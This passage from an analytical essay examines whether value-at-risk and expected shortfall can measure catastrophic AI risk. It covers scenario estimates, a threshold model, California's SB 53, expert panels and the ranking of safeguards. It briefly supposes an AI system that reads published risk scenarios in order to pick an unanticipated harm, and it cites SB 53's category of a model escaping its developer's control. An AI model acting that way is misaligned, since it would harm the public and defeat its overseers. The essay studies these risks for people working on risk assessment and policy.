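The process is designed to produce an expected annual loss, which here is $2.2 billion. The same inputs give a 97.5% VaR of zero, because the three scenarios have a combined probability of 1.11%. The 97.5% ES is $88 billion (2.2/0.025), again 40 times the expected loss. When the total probability of a loss is smaller than the tail probability, ES ranks risks in the same order as expected loss does.

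The total includes only disasters that someone has imagined. If there is also a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster that nobody has thought of, the true ES is about $2.1 trillion instead of $88 billion. Carpenter and colleagues accept this limit and argue that each round reduces what is missing. They calculate that an analyst who doesn't speculate, but has a 20% chance of noticing each imagined disaster anyway, would miss 80% of the expected loss from those disasters.

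This calculation takes the underwriters' estimates as the standard of comparison. Even where the model adds errors to the estimated losses, those errors average zero. That assumption is plausible for car bombs, because insurers have long experience with explosions and damage claims, but underwriters with no AI disasters to learn from could all be wrong in the same direction.

The model also assumes that disasters are independent and arrive at a constant rate, although a new way of attacking computer systems could cause several in a row. Unlike a storm, an AI system trying to cause harm might read the published scenarios and choose something that wasn't among them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

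### A threshold and the tail beyond it

Another approach is to try to derive the shape of the tail from a theory of how AI systems fail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers a random quantity α, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it. The loss is zero while α is below a critical value c. Once α passes c, the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large.

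In the main example, the size of the jump grows with the square root of α − c. If the loss is the fourth power of the jump, and the constants are set to 1, the loss is (α − c)². The chance that it exceeds y is then

P(L > y) = P(α > c + √y).

If α has a Pareto tail with an index of 3, the loss has an index of 1.5, and ES far out in the tail is three times VaR. If the loss were the sixth power of the jump, its index would be 1 and ES would be infinite. If α were normally distributed, the loss wouldn't have a Pareto tail under either rule. The shape of the tail therefore depends on what is assumed about α and about how harm grows with the jump. Perrier has no data for either assumption, and says it is an open question what α would represent in a real AI system.

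Perrier's theorem also has a mathematical problem. It assumes that the chance of a loss above y equals the chance that α exceeds c by some margin, and that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of an enormous loss would then be about the same as the chance of crossing the threshold c. But the chance that a finite loss exceeds y must fall to zero as y increases, while the chance of crossing the threshold stays fixed. In the square-root example, the margin is √y, which grows with y instead of shrinking.

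A weaker result does hold. A loss can occur only if α reaches the threshold, so the chance of any loss is at most the chance of reaching it. A developer who knew the threshold and could keep that chance down to 1% would have a 97.5% VaR of zero. ES could still be anything up to 3.2 billion deaths, because making α less likely to reach the threshold doesn't limit how many people die if it does.

### A finite average, if there is a ceiling

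Expected shortfall requires losses to have a finite average. Deaths meet this requirement because the toll cannot exceed the number of people now alive, but losses in money have no such obvious maximum.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite. They also assume that the averages of the loss squared, cubed and raised to every higher power can be derived from a single function, which requires those averages to be finite too. No unbounded Pareto loss meets this second assumption, whatever its index, because the average of a high enough power is always infinite. Carpenter and colleagues note that other researchers have put extreme losses into similar models, but their own formulas would work only if the loss were capped or had a thinner tail.

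Even when losses are counted in deaths, the maximum loss is open to dispute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which includes more than the people alive today. If an analyst counts extinction as the loss of a trillion present and future lives, a 1% chance of it adds 400 billion to the 97.5% ES, compared with 3.2 billion if only people alive today are counted. As with capped Pareto losses and the dismal theorem, the average is finite only because someone has chosen a maximum loss. In this case the choice is an ethical one that data on AI could not settle.

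### Very little to check against

Nobody can backtest a forecast of human extinction, because any record that people are alive to keep will contain no extinctions, whether the true chance was 0.1% or 30%. A long run of safe years is evidence against a very high constant annual risk, but it is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

Forecasts of smaller catastrophes are easier to check. In the survey's business-as-usual scenario, the experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by September 2030 and the other six at least 5%, so the expected number of catastrophic outcomes is at least 2.1. If none occurs, that will be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, but it won't be decisive. Even if the risks were independent, those minimum probabilities would give an 11% chance of no catastrophes, and the chance could be much higher if the risks tend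 to occur together. Governments may also have taken precautions by then, in which case the business-as-usual forecast would no longer apply.

Incident reports will provide more data on less severe failures. Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. From 2027, the office must produce an anonymized annual summary. These reports could help check whether a developer's estimates for injuries or small losses of control are about right. They would be much less useful for checking estimates of a disaster a million times larger, which might happen in a completely different way.

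### Nobody can hold capital against extinction

If a trading desk's ES is $20 million, $20 million of capital will cover the average loss in its tail. An ES of 3.2 billion deaths can't be used to set a reserve, because no amount of capital can reverse deaths. The axiom that adding a dollar of cash reduces the risk figure by a dollar, one of the four axioms of coherence, has no useful meaning when the loss is measured in lives.

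Measuring the developer's own loss in money brings back the problem of capped liability. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe it out, and faces no other losses. Its 97.5% ES is $200 billion whether the disaster would cost the rest of the world $1 trillion or kill everyone.

The survey found a similar split between the people who make decisions and those who would suffer from them. Experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm.

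A risk figure could still be used to prohibit an activity instead of to set a reserve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers only measures that make harm less likely or less severe. It leaves out accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else, since neither reduces the harm. For catastrophes, a limit on ES would have to reduce the harm too, by stopping a developer from training or releasing a model until ES fell within the limit.

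### What the law measures instead

SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to harm above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't specify a probability, a time horizon or an average loss, and the law doesn't require VaR or ES.

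VaR gives the loss for a chosen probability, whereas SB 53 sets a loss threshold and describes the probability only in words. If the law allowed at most a 2.5% chance a year of exceeding $1 billion, it would be the same as requiring a one-year 97.5% VaR of no more than $1 billion. It would also have VaR's main weakness, because it would count a disaster that kills 51 people the same as one that kills 8 billion.

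Legislators lowered that threshold to 50 people from the 100 in an earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed. They also chose the wording about probability. In 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasted the law with New York's RAISE Act, then still a proposal, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 1% chance of a billion deaths could well be foreseeable and material, but few people would call it probable.

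The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They could include an ES calculation, but the law specifically requires them to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which a developer can test for before any disaster has happened. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI, so regulators are unlikely to have settled on a tail measure.

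Discussions of tolerable risk also tend to use the probability of passing a threshold. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That judgement needs only one point on the loss distribution, so it doesn't account for how bad the catastrophe would be.

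### Several forecasts instead of one

Supporters of tail measures can answer some of these objections by no longer assuming that there is a single correct distribution. Taking the highest average loss over a fixed set of forecasts gives a coherent risk measure, by the representation theorem. Suppose three experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 3% and 30%. Counting only deaths from extinction, their forecasts give average losses of 8 million, 240 million and 2.4 billion deaths, so the measure is 2.4 billion. If all three agree that a safeguard would cut the chance of extinction tenfold, the measure drops to 240 million.

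The 97.5% ES of the most pessimistic forecast would stay at 8 billion. ES is also a highest average over a set of forecasts, but at this level the set includes every forecast that makes no outcome more than 40 times as likely as the original forecast does. If the original probability of extinction is above 2.5%, the set therefore includes a forecast in which extinction is certain. A panel of real experts provides a narrower set of forecasts, and its members can disagree about extinction without any of them treating it as certain.

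The weakness is that one expert determines the result. Adding a fourth expert who puts the chance at 90% would raise the measure from 2.4 billion to 7.2 billion, whatever the other three think. Whoever picks the panel has great control over the result, especially if experts can nominate themselves.

### Ranking safeguards

A more modest use is to compare two safeguards under the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. One safeguard would halve the chance of extinction, and the other would prevent the accident.

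| | 97.5% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10 million | 3.21 billion |
| Halve the chance of extinction | 10 million | 1.61 billion |
| Eliminate the accident | 0 | 3.20 billion |

Eliminating the accident is the better safeguard by VaR, but reducing the chance of extinction is better by ES. The ES ranking holds for any initial chance of extinction between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 20, so experts whose estimates differ by a factor of several hundred could still agree on which safeguard to choose. Above 1 in 20, ES is 8 billion with either safeguard, so it can't rank them.

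Judging by the average would also favour reducing the chance of extinction in this example, and the average never gets stuck at the maximum. ES has a clearer advantage when AI also brings large benefits. Suppose AI saves 100 million lives in 99% of outcomes and kills everyone in the other 1%. On average it saves 19 million lives, so a regulator who looked only at the average would approve it. The 97.5% ES is 3.14 billion deaths, because only a small part of the benefit falls within the tail. Someone who thinks that lives saved in one future can't make up for extinction in another has a reason to prefer ES, although using ES to reflect this moral view doesn't justify it.

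Critics reply that these figures only restate the assumptions behind them. For extinction, an expert supplies the chance that it happens, and the analyst chooses the number of deaths to count and the confidence level. Multiplying a 1% chance by 8 billion deaths and dividing by 0.025 gives 3.2 billion. This calculation adds no knowledge about AI, but its result, published as an official figure, can look more like a measurement than the 1% guess behind it.

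This criticism is convincing when ES is used to state how dangerous AI is. It is weaker when ES is used to compare safeguards, because the analyst can vary the assumptions and see whether the ranking changes. Such a comparison still needs an estimate of how much each safeguard would reduce the danger, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts which specific precautions would work.
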